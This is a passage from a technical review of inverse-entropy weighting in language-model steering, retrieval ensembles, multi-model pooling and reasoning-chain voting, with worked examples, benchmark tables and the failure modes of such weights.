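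The threshold is less strict than the paper's title, *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, suggests, because it is relative to the guide's recent scores. α was below 1 in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark. With α below 1, a guide whose score never changed would be used at every step, however low that score was. This helps explain how a guide that is so often uncertain was still used for 27% to 67% of tokens. TUSA skips the guide at roughly half the steps, but uses it when its score is not far below its recent level, even if that level is low.

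Multiplying by rarity also exempts common words. The most common token has a score of exactly 0, so the guide can never reject it, and a common word that the guide doesn't check can replace a rejected one. Zhu and colleagues argue that high confidence can make up for the low rarity of important words such as "not", but it would have to be several times higher than for a rare word.

The tests of TUSA used five Llama and Mistral models, and a pair of open reward models rated the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. A response won only if it was better on both counts, and the score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. The reported average gains on three safety benchmarks are 7.8, 8.8 and 9.6 points, but these averages include comparisons with the unsteered model and with a method that retrains it. Against MARA alone, which uses the same guide at every token, the average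 gains are 6.9, 4.2 and 3.4 points. On two benchmarks of general instructions, TUSA beat MARA by 4.9 and 5.6 points.

One half of the score rose and the other fell. The table compares TUSA with MARA on the safety benchmarks, where a negative number means steering every token did better.

| Base model | Helpfulness, average of three | Harmlessness: SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
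| Mistral-7B v0.1 | +27.2 | −5.5 | −11.6 | −7.2 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | +18.1 | +4.5 | −19.6 | −6.4 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | +7.4 | −1.5 | −10.1 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.5 | +3.5 | +12.6 | +11.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +3.8 | +4.0 | −0.6 | +1.6 |

Harmlessness fell in 9 of the 15 comparisons, and in 8 of the 9 with Mistral models. Most of this drop doesn't show in the overall score, which counts a response that is more helpful but more harmful as a tie. With Mistral v0.2 on BeaverTails, TUSA's response was more harmful 418 times and less harmful 281 times, yet TUSA finished 4.7 points ahead overall, with 159 wins, 126 losses and 415 ties. For the Mistral models, TUSA mostly traded safety for helpfulness, which is a bad trade if the guide is meant to prevent harm.

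Choosing which steps to steer helps, since steering the same share of tokens at random scored 6.0 to 12.2 points lower on average, depending on the benchmark. But the guide's entropy may not be the main reason. When Zhu and colleagues dropped the rarity score and used confidence alone, the gain over MARA averaged 2.0 points across six values of α, compared with 8.3 for the full method. They did not test rarity without confidence, so the experiments don't show how much the entropy adds.

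TUSA doesn't save much time either. It needs the guide's distribution at every step, so unlike a gate on the base model's entropy, it can't decide before the guide runs. In a profile of Llama-3.1-8B, TUSA skipped the full check at 62% of steps and cut the guide's evaluations from 5.4 to 1.6 per step, but the total running time barely changed because the base model accounted for 94% of it.

### Weighting documents

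Inverse weights are easier to justify when one model produces all the distributions. An example from 2024 concerns questions that a model answers from retrieved documents. The usual approach is to paste all the documents into the prompt, but models then tend to overlook those in the middle. Qiu, Ou and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Based Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, had the model read each document separately, together with the question and the answer so far. Their method, LeEns (short for low-entropy ensemble), combines the resulting next-token distributions:

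log p(v) = Σ w(j) log p(v, given document j) + a constant

The method recomputes the weights w(j) at every token as a softmax of −bH. At b = 0, all documents count equally. Qiu and colleagues set b to 4 for one model and 10 for the other three. At b = 10, a document whose entropy is only 0.23 nats lower than another's gets ten times the weight, so a small difference in entropy can let one document dominate.

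The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with pasting all the documents into the prompt. Each figure is an average over four sets of factual questions, with 5, 10 and 20 documents per question.

| Model | Equal weights | Weights from the search engine's similarity scores | Entropy weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −9.4 | −1.6 | +2.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | −8.9 | −1.3 | +1.7 |
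| Mistral-7B | −0.5 | +1.0 | +4.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | −2.7 | −1.6 | +1.0 |

Entropy weights beat equal weights by 3.7 to 11.9 points, which is good evidence that the weighting itself helps. Their advantage over simple pasting was smaller and less reliable. On Natural Questions, Llama-3-8B did worse with LeEns than with pasting at all three document counts. The method took 11% to 16% longer per token in a test with Llama-2-7B.

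A separate experiment suggests why the weights worked. Qiu and colleagues mixed one document that contained the answer with distractors, which were documents on similar subjects that didn't. The entropy of the first answer token was generally lower when the model read the right document. The search engine's similarity score was higher for the right document than for a distractor only about 57% of the time. The same model read every document, so differences in entropy came from the documents, not from differences in calibration between models.

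### Pooling several models

Calibration matters when the sources are different models, because an overconfident model has low entropy even when it is wrong. *SCoOP* (Yu, Jalaian and Bastian, 2026) combines models that answer multiple-choice questions about images, weighting each model by the inverse of its entropy. Each model answers a question several times, and its distribution is the share of its answers that go to each option. The entropy is therefore over answers rather than next tokens, as in the version of semantic entropy that counts samples.

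In an example from Yu and colleagues' paper, one model answers A once and D twice, and another answers B, C and D once each. Their entropies are 0.637 and 1.099 nats. Each model's weight is the inverse of its entropy, and dividing by the total gives weights of 0.63 and 0.37. The system picks option D, which scores 0.63 × 2/3 + 0.37 × 1/3 = 0.54. D would also have won with equal weights, scoring 0.50. The paper also uses the entropy of the pooled distribution to measure how far to trust the answer. As written, the formula for the weights is undefined when all of a model's samples agree, because the entropy is then zero.

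SCoOP combined three models of 72 to 78 billion parameters on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with images. The pooled entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.757 for majority voting and 0.732 for trusting the model with the lowest entropy. Average accuracy as the system declined more and more of its least certain questions was 0.907 for SCoOP, 0.840 for majority voting and 0.818 for the lowest-entropy model.

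SCoOP's accuracy was 0.1 to 0.6 points below majority voting at three of four model sizes and 0.7 points above it at the largest. Its benefit is therefore in identifying which answers to doubt, and even that may owe little to the 1/H weights. With three models, a majority vote can split only three ways (3–0, 2–1 or 1–1–1), so its entropy takes just three values and can't rank questions finely. Any average of the models' probabilities would avoid this problem, but neither of the two methods Yu and colleagues compared with SCoOP is an equal-weight average, so their results don't isolate the effect of the weights.

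Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *Federated Inference*, but with image classifiers instead of language models. They imagine organisations that each train a classifier on private data and then pool the predictions, with weights from a softmax of −H. The table gives accuracy at the two extremes they tested, one where the classifiers saw very different mixes of classes and one where they saw nearly the same mix.

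| Images | Classifiers | Different data: equal weights | Entropy weights | Similar data: equal weights | Entropy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 3 | 71.5% | 74.9% | 86.05% | 86.02% |
| Abdominal scans (OrganAMNIST) | 3 | 70.8% | 75.1% | 91.96% | 91.98% |
| Objects, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 7 | 34.6% | 36.9% | 46.0% | 44.7% |
| Objects, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5 | 28.6% | 26.3% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

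Entropy weights usually helped when the classifiers were trained on different data, because a classifier tends to be less certain about classes that were rare in its training data. When the classifiers had similar data, the weights made no difference or did slight harm. The CIFAR-10 result with different data is an exception, since the best single classifier scored 40.5%, well above either average. Seo and colleagues note that a model trained on only a few classes can be confident and wrong about the others, and its low entropy then gives it more weight. The CIFAR-10 result also varied widely between repeated runs.

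There is less evidence from language models. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) combined the next-token distributions of several models on text unlike their training data, and found that softmax weights based on entropy did no better than equal weights.

### Weighting whole chains of reasoning

The sources can also be several attempts by one model at the same problem. In self-consistency, a common method, the model writes a number of separate chains of reasoning and the most frequent final answer wins. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, replace the equal votes with inverse-entropy weights. For each chain, they compute the entropy at every token from the five highest log-probabilities, average it over the chain to get H, and set

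w = 1/max(H, 10⁻¹⁰)

The answer with the largest total weight wins. They measure H in bits, which doesn't change the result.

The table compares the two kinds of vote over six separate chains. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. The AIME set has 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

| Model and test | Majority vote | Inverse-entropy vote | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME | 50.0% | 53.3% | 1 problem |
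| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 53.3% | 56.7% | 1 problem |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME | 36.7% | 40.0% | 1 problem |
| Kimi-K2, AIME | 63.3% | 66.7% | 1 problem |
| Qwen3-235B, GPQA Diamond | 67.7% | 68.2% | 1 question |
| Kimi-K2, GPQA Diamond | 72.2% | 73.7% | 3 questions |

The gains of 0.5 to 3.4 points amount to eight more right answers out of 516. Accuracy was higher with the weights in all six comparisons, but the difference of one problem in each AIME test could easily be chance.

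Weighting the votes this way should produce small gains. To overturn a lead of three votes to two, the two chains must average more than 1.5 times the weight per chain of the other three. All the chains come from one model working on one problem, and each H is an average over as many as 4,096 tokens, so the entropies probably don't often differ that much. If so, the weights would mainly break ties, which can easily occur with six chains.

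Sharma and Chopra got larger gains from having the model write chains in sequence, with each one reviewing and revising the last, than from weighting votes by entropy. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six sequential chains and 30.0% with six separate ones. A plain majority vote over the sequential chains also scored 76.7%, so the entropy weights contributed nothing to that improvement. Across 30 tests with sequential chains, inverse-entropy voting beat the majority vote in 17, tied in 12 and lost in 1.

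To check that five log-probabilities are enough, Sharma and Chopra repeated four of the sequential tests with k = 10, 15 and 20. Accuracy was identical every time. They take this as a sign of robustness, but a better explanation is that the weights rarely changed the result of the vote. In those four tests, inverse-entropy voting had answered only two, two, one and zero more questions correctly than the majority vote. Adding the sixth to twentieth candidates also raises the entropy of every chain, so the relative weights stay much the same.

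They also replaced the average entropy of each chain with its median, maximum and minimum, and accuracy again stayed exactly the same in all six tests. This is harder to explain, because these measures should rank the chains quite differently and the weights were clearly changing some results. In one of the tests, GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA Diamond, the weights had gained a net eight questions over the majority vote. The order of the chains may be part of the reason. If later revisions tend to have lower entropy by most measures, the weights favour later answers under any of those measures. Weights that simply grew with a chain's position gained four of the same eight questions.

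Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* that accuracy after a vote is a poor test of the weights. Suppose four of five chains give the same wrong answer with a weight of 1 each, and the fifth gives the right answer with a weight of 2. The weights rank the chains perfectly, but the wrong answer still wins by 4 to 2. It would also win if the weight of 2 went to one of the wrong chains.

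Zhou and colleagues therefore tested directly whether measures of certainty show which problems a model is likely to solve, and which of several answers to one problem is right. They used five open models on AIME and GPQA Diamond. Every measure did better at the first task. For picking the right answer, low average entropy was no better than chance, or slightly worse, with two Qwen3 models and the larger of two Gemma 4 models, and close to chance with GPT-OSS-20B. The signal was fairly strong only for the smaller Gemma model.

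Inverse-entropy voting needs the second kind of information, because it only compares answers to the same problem. A chain's average entropy also depends on what the chain contains. All five models predicted digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation with higher certainty than ordinary words, so a chain with more algebra and less explanation can get more weight even if it is no more likely to be right.

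The weak signal about which answer is right was stronger near the end of a chain, while the signal about a problem's difficulty appeared early. Zhou and colleagues' method therefore uses the first part of each response to decide how many more to generate, then weights the votes by certainty over the final part. It scored 79.54%, compared with 78.71% for a majority vote over 256 responses, and generated 17.6% as many tokens. It used fewer tokens because of the early decision about how many responses to generate. Weighting the votes raised average accuracy by an amount that varied by model.

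## How inverse-entropy weights fail and how to limit the damage

An inverse-entropy weight makes sense only if it uses the entropy of the source being weighted, as in TUSA. Setting the guidance strength β to 1/H, where H is the base model's entropy, breaks this rule.

### Steering hardest where the model is certain

With the base model's entropy, β is 6.9 in the decisive example and 0.74 in the open one. As before, the table assumes that the guide scores the second candidate 1 and the others 0.

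| Strength | Decisive: second candidate | KL divergence | Open: second candidate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 4.7% | 0.02 nats | 52.0% | 0.12 nats |
| β = 1/H | 94.5% | 3.60 nats | 45.6% | 0.07 nats |

With β = 1/H, a preference of 0.58 points is enough to override a token that the model gives 97% probability, whereas β = 1 would require 4 points.

The more certain the base model is, the less it takes to overrule it. If there are only two candidates and the first leads by Δ logits, the entropy is

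H = log(1 + exp(−Δ)) + Δ/(1 + exp(Δ))

The guide changes the top token when β times its preference for another token exceeds the top token's lead, Δ. With β = 1/H, the preference must exceed ΔH. The entropy H falls so quickly as the lead grows that ΔH never rises above 0.74, and it approaches zero for large leads. At Δ = 10, the top token has 99.995% of the probability, but a preference of 0.005 points is enough to replace it.

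About half the tokens that Wang, Yu and colleagues analysed had an entropy below 0.01 nats, which would put β above 100. At that weight, tiny differences in the guide's scores would produce misspellings and syntax errors. The entropy rebound that Hu and colleagues observed under heavy steering is a milder form of the same problem.

Taking H from the guide corrects the direction but can count the guide's confidence twice. Suppose the guide's scores equal the decisive example's logits. The top score leads by 4 points, and multiplying by 6.9 turns that lead into a push of 27 logits. With the open example's scores, a lead of 0.2 becomes a push of 0.15. The weighting therefore turns a 20-fold difference in leads into a more than 180-fold difference in pushes. If a reward model gives one candidate an extreme score by mistake, the entropy of its scores is low, so the formula magnifies the mistake.

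### One source takes nearly all the weight

Suppose three sources have entropies of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.6 nats. Weighting by 1/H gives them about 96%, 2% and 2% of the total weight, while a softmax of −H gives them 46%, 28% and 26%.

The 96% share removes most of the benefit of having three sources. If their errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the weighted average is proportional to the sum of the squared shares. One divided by that sum gives an effective number of sources, 1.07 under 1/H and 2.79 under the softmax.

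The weight is also least reliable where it is largest. The first source's measured entropy of 0.01 nats gives it a weight of 100, but if the true entropy is 0.005 nats higher or lower, the weight should be 67 or 200. At 0.5 nats, the same error changes the weight by only 1%. The weight also depends on k, the number of candidates kept, because small entropies come mostly from the less likely candidates. Keeping two candidates instead of four in the decisive example lowers the entropy from 0.146 to 0.090 nats and raises the weight from 6.9 to 11.1.

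Sharma and Chopra set a floor of 10⁻¹⁰ on entropy, which still allows a weight of ten billion. This probably matters little when entropy is averaged over a whole chain of reasoning. But at a single step, a sampling filter can leave one source with only one token and therefore zero entropy, and that source alone then determines the outcome.

A softmax in the formula doesn't always prevent this. *CASCADE Your Datasets for Cross-Mode Knowledge Retrieval of Language Models* (2025) combines models that read different lengths of the preceding text. It applies a softmax to −log(−c), where c is the log-probability of a model's top token. The softmax's exponential cancels the logarithm, so each model's weight is proportional to 1/(−c). This grows even faster than 1/H, because the top token's surprisal never exceeds the entropy. A source with the decisive distribution would get 39 times the weight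 of one with the open distribution, compared with 9 times under 1/H.

Extreme weights can also destabilise training, as Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *GIFT* when fine-tuning diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens. GIFT masks high-entropy tokens more often and divides each masked token's loss by its probability of being masked, so a low-entropy token is rarely masked but has a large weight when it is. When a token with the average masking rate has a 50% chance of being masked, a token with a hundredth of the average rate gets a weight of 145.

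The largest gradient norm during training was 646.1 with entropy as the masking rate and 46.2 with the square root of entropy. The medians were similar, at 0.47 and 0.43, so the difference came from occasional extremes. Taking the square root turns a ratio of one hundredth into one tenth, which would reduce the weight of 145 to about 15.

### Settings change the weight

Because 1/H changes sharply when entropy is small, small differences in measured entropy caused by settings such as temperature can change the weights a lot. The table shows the weights of the two examples at three temperatures.

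| T | Decisive: 1/H | Open: 1/H | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 278 | 0.81 | 343 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.74 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.73 | 1.9 |

Every row uses the same logits. If a developer tunes a method at T = 1 and later measures entropy at T = 0.5, the weighting changes from strongly favoring the decisive source to effectively excluding the open one.

Truncation can cause errors of similar size. In the earlier example of a character's name, the weight is 6.9 with k = 4 but only 0.24 with the whole vocabulary.

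### Entropies from different models

Even with identical settings, entropies from two models may not be comparable, partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are equally unsure whether a story is set in Lisbon or Porto. The first model has a single token for each name, so its entropy is 0.69 nats. The second splits each name into two tokens. Its entropy is 0.69 nats at the first token and zero at the second, because the first token determines the second. The second model's average entropy per token is therefore half as high, so 1/H gives it twice the weight for the same uncertainty.

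Dividing each entropy by the logarithm of the vocabulary size doesn't solve this. For vocabularies of 32,000 and 150,000 tokens, the logarithms are 10.4 and 11.9, so normalising changes the relative weights by only 15%. It also doesn't change how many tokens a name is split into.

Differences in calibration cause larger distortions. If one model's logits are twice another's, both rank the tokens in the same order, but the first has lower entropy, as if its temperature had been halved. In the decisive example, the first model would get 40 times the weight of the second. Post-training can have a similar but smaller effect. The fall in entropy that Liu measured is enough to raise a model's weight by about half.

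In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of 14 language models that judged other models' answers. The test set, JudgeBench, has 350 pairs of responses in which one is correct and the other contains a subtle error. For eight of the models, they measured confidence from the probabilities of the tokens that named the chosen response. GPT-4o chose correctly 51% of the time, with an expected calibration error of 45 percentage points, and DeepSeek-R1 chose correctly 78% of the time, with an error of 7 points.

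These figures are consistent with an average confidence of about 96% for GPT-4o and at most 85% for DeepSeek-R1. A choice between two options has an entropy of 0.17 nats at 96% confidence and 0.42 nats at 85%. At those levels, weighting by 1/H would give GPT-4o about two and a half times the weight of DeepSeek-R1, although GPT-4o was barely more accurate than chance.

### Repetition looks like confidence

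Once a model has repeated a phrase several times, the next repetition is easy to predict, so the entropy of the next-token distribution falls whether or not the phrase is correct.

Suppose a sound chain of reasoning has an average entropy of 0.3 nats over 1,000 tokens. A second chain also averages 0.3 nats for its first 200 tokens, then repeats itself at 0.01 nats per token for the remaining 800. Its overall average is 0.068 nats, so weighting votes by 1/H gives it 4.4 times the weight of the sound chain. If the second chain gives an answer before it starts repeating, that answer can win against a different answer shared by four sound chains.

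Repetition can sustain itself when several models choose each token together. A model that starts repeating a phrase becomes more certain, so it gets more weight, and the repeated words it adds make the next repetition more likely. Averaging entropy over a longer window doesn't help if the loop fills the window. Checking directly for repeated phrases is simpler and doesn't require measuring entropy.

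### An inverse weight in a diffusion model

In *EntRGi*, Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) compared an entropy weight with its inverse in a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over many steps, in no fixed order. At each step, they used the gradient of a reward model to estimate which changes to the logits would raise the reward, then moved the logits in that direction.

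A reward model takes tokens as embeddings, which are vectors of numbers, but a masked position has only a probability distribution over tokens. One solution is a soft embedding, the average of all the tokens' embeddings weighted by their probabilities. The gradient is then correct for the input, but the reward model was not trained on such averages. An earlier method, APS, instead samples a token and gives the reward model its embedding. The input is then a real token, but APS applies the gradient from that one token to the whole distribution.

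EntRGi (short for Entropy-aware Reward Guidance) mixes the two:

input = (1 − w) × soft embedding + w × sampled token's embedding

with w = H/log K, where K is the size of the vocabulary. The gradient passes only through the soft embedding. When entropy is low, the soft embedding is already close to a real token's, so the reward model can read it reliably. When entropy is high, it is a blend of many tokens and may resemble none of them, so EntRGi relies more on the sample.

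We can see this in the two examples by treating their four candidates as the whole vocabulary and giving them perpendicular embeddings of length 1. In the decisive example, the soft embedding lies 0.03 from the nearest token, and EntRGi sets w to 0.105. In the open example, the distance is 0.76 and w is 0.969. If the leading token is sampled in the open example, the mixed input lies 0.02 from that token's embedding. With the inverse weight, w = 1 − H/log K, it would lie 0.74 away.

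The experiments used Dream, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, and a reward model with 1.7 billion. Tejaswi and colleagues generated four responses to each of 320 prompts per benchmark and repeated the process five times. The table gives the average reward of the best response for each prompt.

| Method | w | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four, unguided | – | 2.99 | 1.65 | 5.11 |
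| Soft embeddings only | 0 | 3.95 | 2.30 | 5.45 |
| APS | 1 | 3.62 | 1.87 | 5.11 |
| EntRGi | H/log K | 3.91 | 2.44 | 5.70 |
| Inverse variant | 1 − H/log K | 3.58 | 1.84 | 5.24 |

The inverse variant scored lower than EntRGi on all three benchmarks, although the difference on RewardBench 2 is within the margin of error. These scores come from the same reward model that guided generation. The differences were smaller when a separate judge rated the responses from 1 to 5. EntRGi scored 3.98 and the inverse variant 3.90 on JudgeBench, and they scored 4.04 and 4.00 on RM-Bench.

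This is only indirect evidence about guidance strength. The weight w determines the reward model's input, while the strength depends on the step size and the number of gradient steps, which were the same for both variants. Reversing the weight also changed its average. The maximum entropy, log K, is about 11 nats, so at an entropy of 2 nats w is 0.18 in EntRGi and 0.82 in the inverse. The inverse therefore uses mostly sampled tokens, as APS does, and scores close to APS. Soft embeddings alone did almost as well as EntRGi, so the inverse may have done worse largely because it used sampled tokens too much, regardless of entropy. Comparing both variants with a constant w equal to EntRGi's average would help separate the effect of the average weight from the effect of varying it with entropy.

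### Tests against equal weights

Entropy weights did no better than equal weights in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a thesis by David Yunis. The small models were trained on simple stories and tested on Simple English Wikipedia, which has a similar vocabulary but different subjects. Yunis chose ensembles he expected to be less uniform than models trained from different random starts, which should have given uneven weights a better chance. The entropy-weighted ensemble had a cross-entropy of 7.69 ± 0.03 nats, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 2,200. On text this unfamiliar, low entropy may be a poor guide to which model is right. The models may also have been too similar for any weighting to matter. In a related experiment, models that Yunis trained to have different internal representations still produced very similar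 outputs.

When Tian and colleagues combined their judges' votes, weighting each judge's confidence by inverse entropy gave 81.7% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for a plain majority vote. That is six more correct choices out of 350, which could be chance. The ECE also fell, from 10.8 to 8.5 percentage points. The paper doesn't give the formula for the weights, so it is unclear how strongly they favoured confident judges.

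DeepSeek-R1 as the only judge did better than the weighted vote, reaching 85.4% when Tian and colleagues took the majority of ten of its answers. An accurate model can therefore work better alone than in a pool where much weaker models also vote.

### Repairs and their costs

No floor, cap or normalisation corrects a guidance strength that uses the wrong model's entropy. Capping β at 1 reduces the second candidate's probability in the decisive example from 94.5% to 4.7%, but β is then 1 in one example and 0.74 in the other, so the strength is almost fixed. If only the base model's entropy is available, an entropy gate or a strength that rises with entropy is a better choice.

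The choice of formula matters more when combining sources. The table shows the share each rule gives to the three sources with entropies of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.6 nats, with k = 4.

| Weight | 0.01 nats | 0.5 nats | 0.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/H | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| 1/√H | 79% | 11% | 10% |
| 1/max(H, 0.1) | 73% | 15% | 12% |
| exp(−H) | 46% | 28% | 26% |
| exp(−10H) | 99% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 1 − H/log k | 45% | 29% | 26% |
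| Rank (3, 2, 1) | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |

**Floors and caps.** A floor is useful only if it is high enough to affect real entropies. The easiest way to choose one is to decide how many times more weight one source may have than another. The highest possible entropy is log k, so a floor of ε limits this ratio to (log k)/ε. With k = 4, a floor of 0.1 allows a ratio of 13.9, and limiting the ratio to 3 requires a floor of 0.46. All sources below the floor get the same weight, which loses little if their entropies differ mostly because of minor candidates.

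**Normalised entropy.** Dividing H by log k makes values easier to compare when k differs, but the inverse of the normalised value can still be extreme. At a fixed k, normalising multiplies every weight by log k, which leaves the shares the same. If the resulting weight sets β, the decisive example's strength rises from 6.9 to 9.5. Subtracting the normalised entropy from 1 keeps the weight between 0 and 1, but the shares then depend on k. With the same three entropies and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the shares would be 34%, 33% and 33%.

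**Softmax weights** are bounded, but they require choosing the multiplier b in exp(−bH). In the table, b = 10 gives the first source an even larger share than 1/H does. Tuning b requires examples with known answers, and the best value can change with the model, as it did for Qiu and colleagues.

**Replacing entropies with their ranks** removes differences in scale. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) ranks three signals of whether generated code is correct, then combines the ranks with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Ranks discard the size of each difference, so entropies of 0.59, 0.60 and 0.61 nats would get the same shares as the entropies in the table. Ranking also requires a set of values to compare against.

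**Calibration on held-out data.** This deals with overconfidence directly. Temperature scaling divides each model's logits by a constant T, chosen to make the average surprisal of the correct tokens in a held-out text as low as possible. If c is the correct token, its surprisal is log Z − z(c)/T, where Z is the divisor of the softmax function. Setting the derivative of the average with respect to T to zero gives

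average of z(c) = average of E[z]

where E[z] is the average logit under the model's own distribution. The entropy is log Z − E[z]/T, so at this temperature

average surprisal of the correct tokens = average entropy

Each model's average entropy then matches its average loss on the held-out text. If one model's logits were exactly twice another's, its fitted temperature would also be twice as high, and the 40-fold difference in weight would disappear. But a model can still be confidently wrong at particular steps, and Tian and colleagues describe temperature scaling as less effective for large models.

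Another option is to ignore entropy and choose fixed weights using held-out data. *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling* (2023) averages several models' probabilities, with weights that minimise cross-entropy on a validation set. This needs no human grading because the correct next word is already in the text. Cross-entropy also measures how well a model predicted that word, while entropy measures only how well it would predict if its own probabilities were correct. But fixed weights can't adapt to a question that a usually weaker model happens to get right.

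Setting weights for whole answers usually requires graded responses. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) tunes the weights of several uncertainty scores on responses already graded for hallucinations. When judges vote between two options and their errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives a judge with graded accuracy a the weight log(a/(1 − a)). DeepSeek-R1's 78% accuracy gives it a weight of 1.28 and GPT-4o's 51% gives it 0.03, reversing their order under 1/H.

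Grading enough answers can take a lot of work. A few hundred are enough to distinguish 78% accuracy from 51%, but distinguishing 78% from 76% takes about 3,500 per model if the models answer separate sets of questions. *Code Is More Than Text* used a small held-out set and tried weights in steps of 0.1, which allows only 66 combinations of weights for three signals. Many of them worked about equally well, so precise tuning may not be necessary.

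*Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) argues that in fine-tuning, neither the correct token's probability nor the entropy is an adequate weight on its own. During generation the correct token is unknown, so entropy has to be paired with a different signal of correctness.

One option is to weight each model by how well its token probabilities agree with the other models', adjusted for entropy, as *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* (2025) does. The paper also filters out tokens on which an assistant model disagrees, partly because matching tokens between vocabularies can introduce errors. This would reduce the influence of a single overconfident model, but not of several models that make the same mistake.

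Tian and colleagues instead gave the judges' decisions and explanations to another language model, which made the final choice. Accuracy was 86.3% with Qwen3-235B, which disagreed with the majority on 46 pairs and was right on 34 of them. Accuracy was only 49.7% with GPT-4o, because it was wrong on 112 of the 118 pairs where it disagreed with the majority. The extra model adds a call for every decision, and its input must include all the explanations.

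A signal derived from the same entropies adds no independent evidence. *Beyond Single Models* (2025) combines models that answer questions about images by searching for the weights that give the combined distribution the lowest entropy. If the combination is an average of probabilities, the search always puts all the weight on one model, because entropy is concave and so is lowest at one end of the line between two distributions. Averaging log-probabilities can avoid this because it raises the probability of tokens that are likely under both models, but the search still favors confident predictions whether or not the confidence is justified.

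**Equal weights** need no entropies, settings or graded answers, so they are a sensible default for sources of similar quality, though they can leave room for improvement. *Ensemble Transfer Learning for Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2023) averages models that identify which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. Its simple average did considerably worse than an oracle that used the correct answers to pick the best model for each decision. Real methods have no such oracle, so the difference is an upper limit on what better weights could gain. Equal weights are a poor choice when some sources are much worse than others, and removing the weak sources may then be better than relying on entropy to find them.
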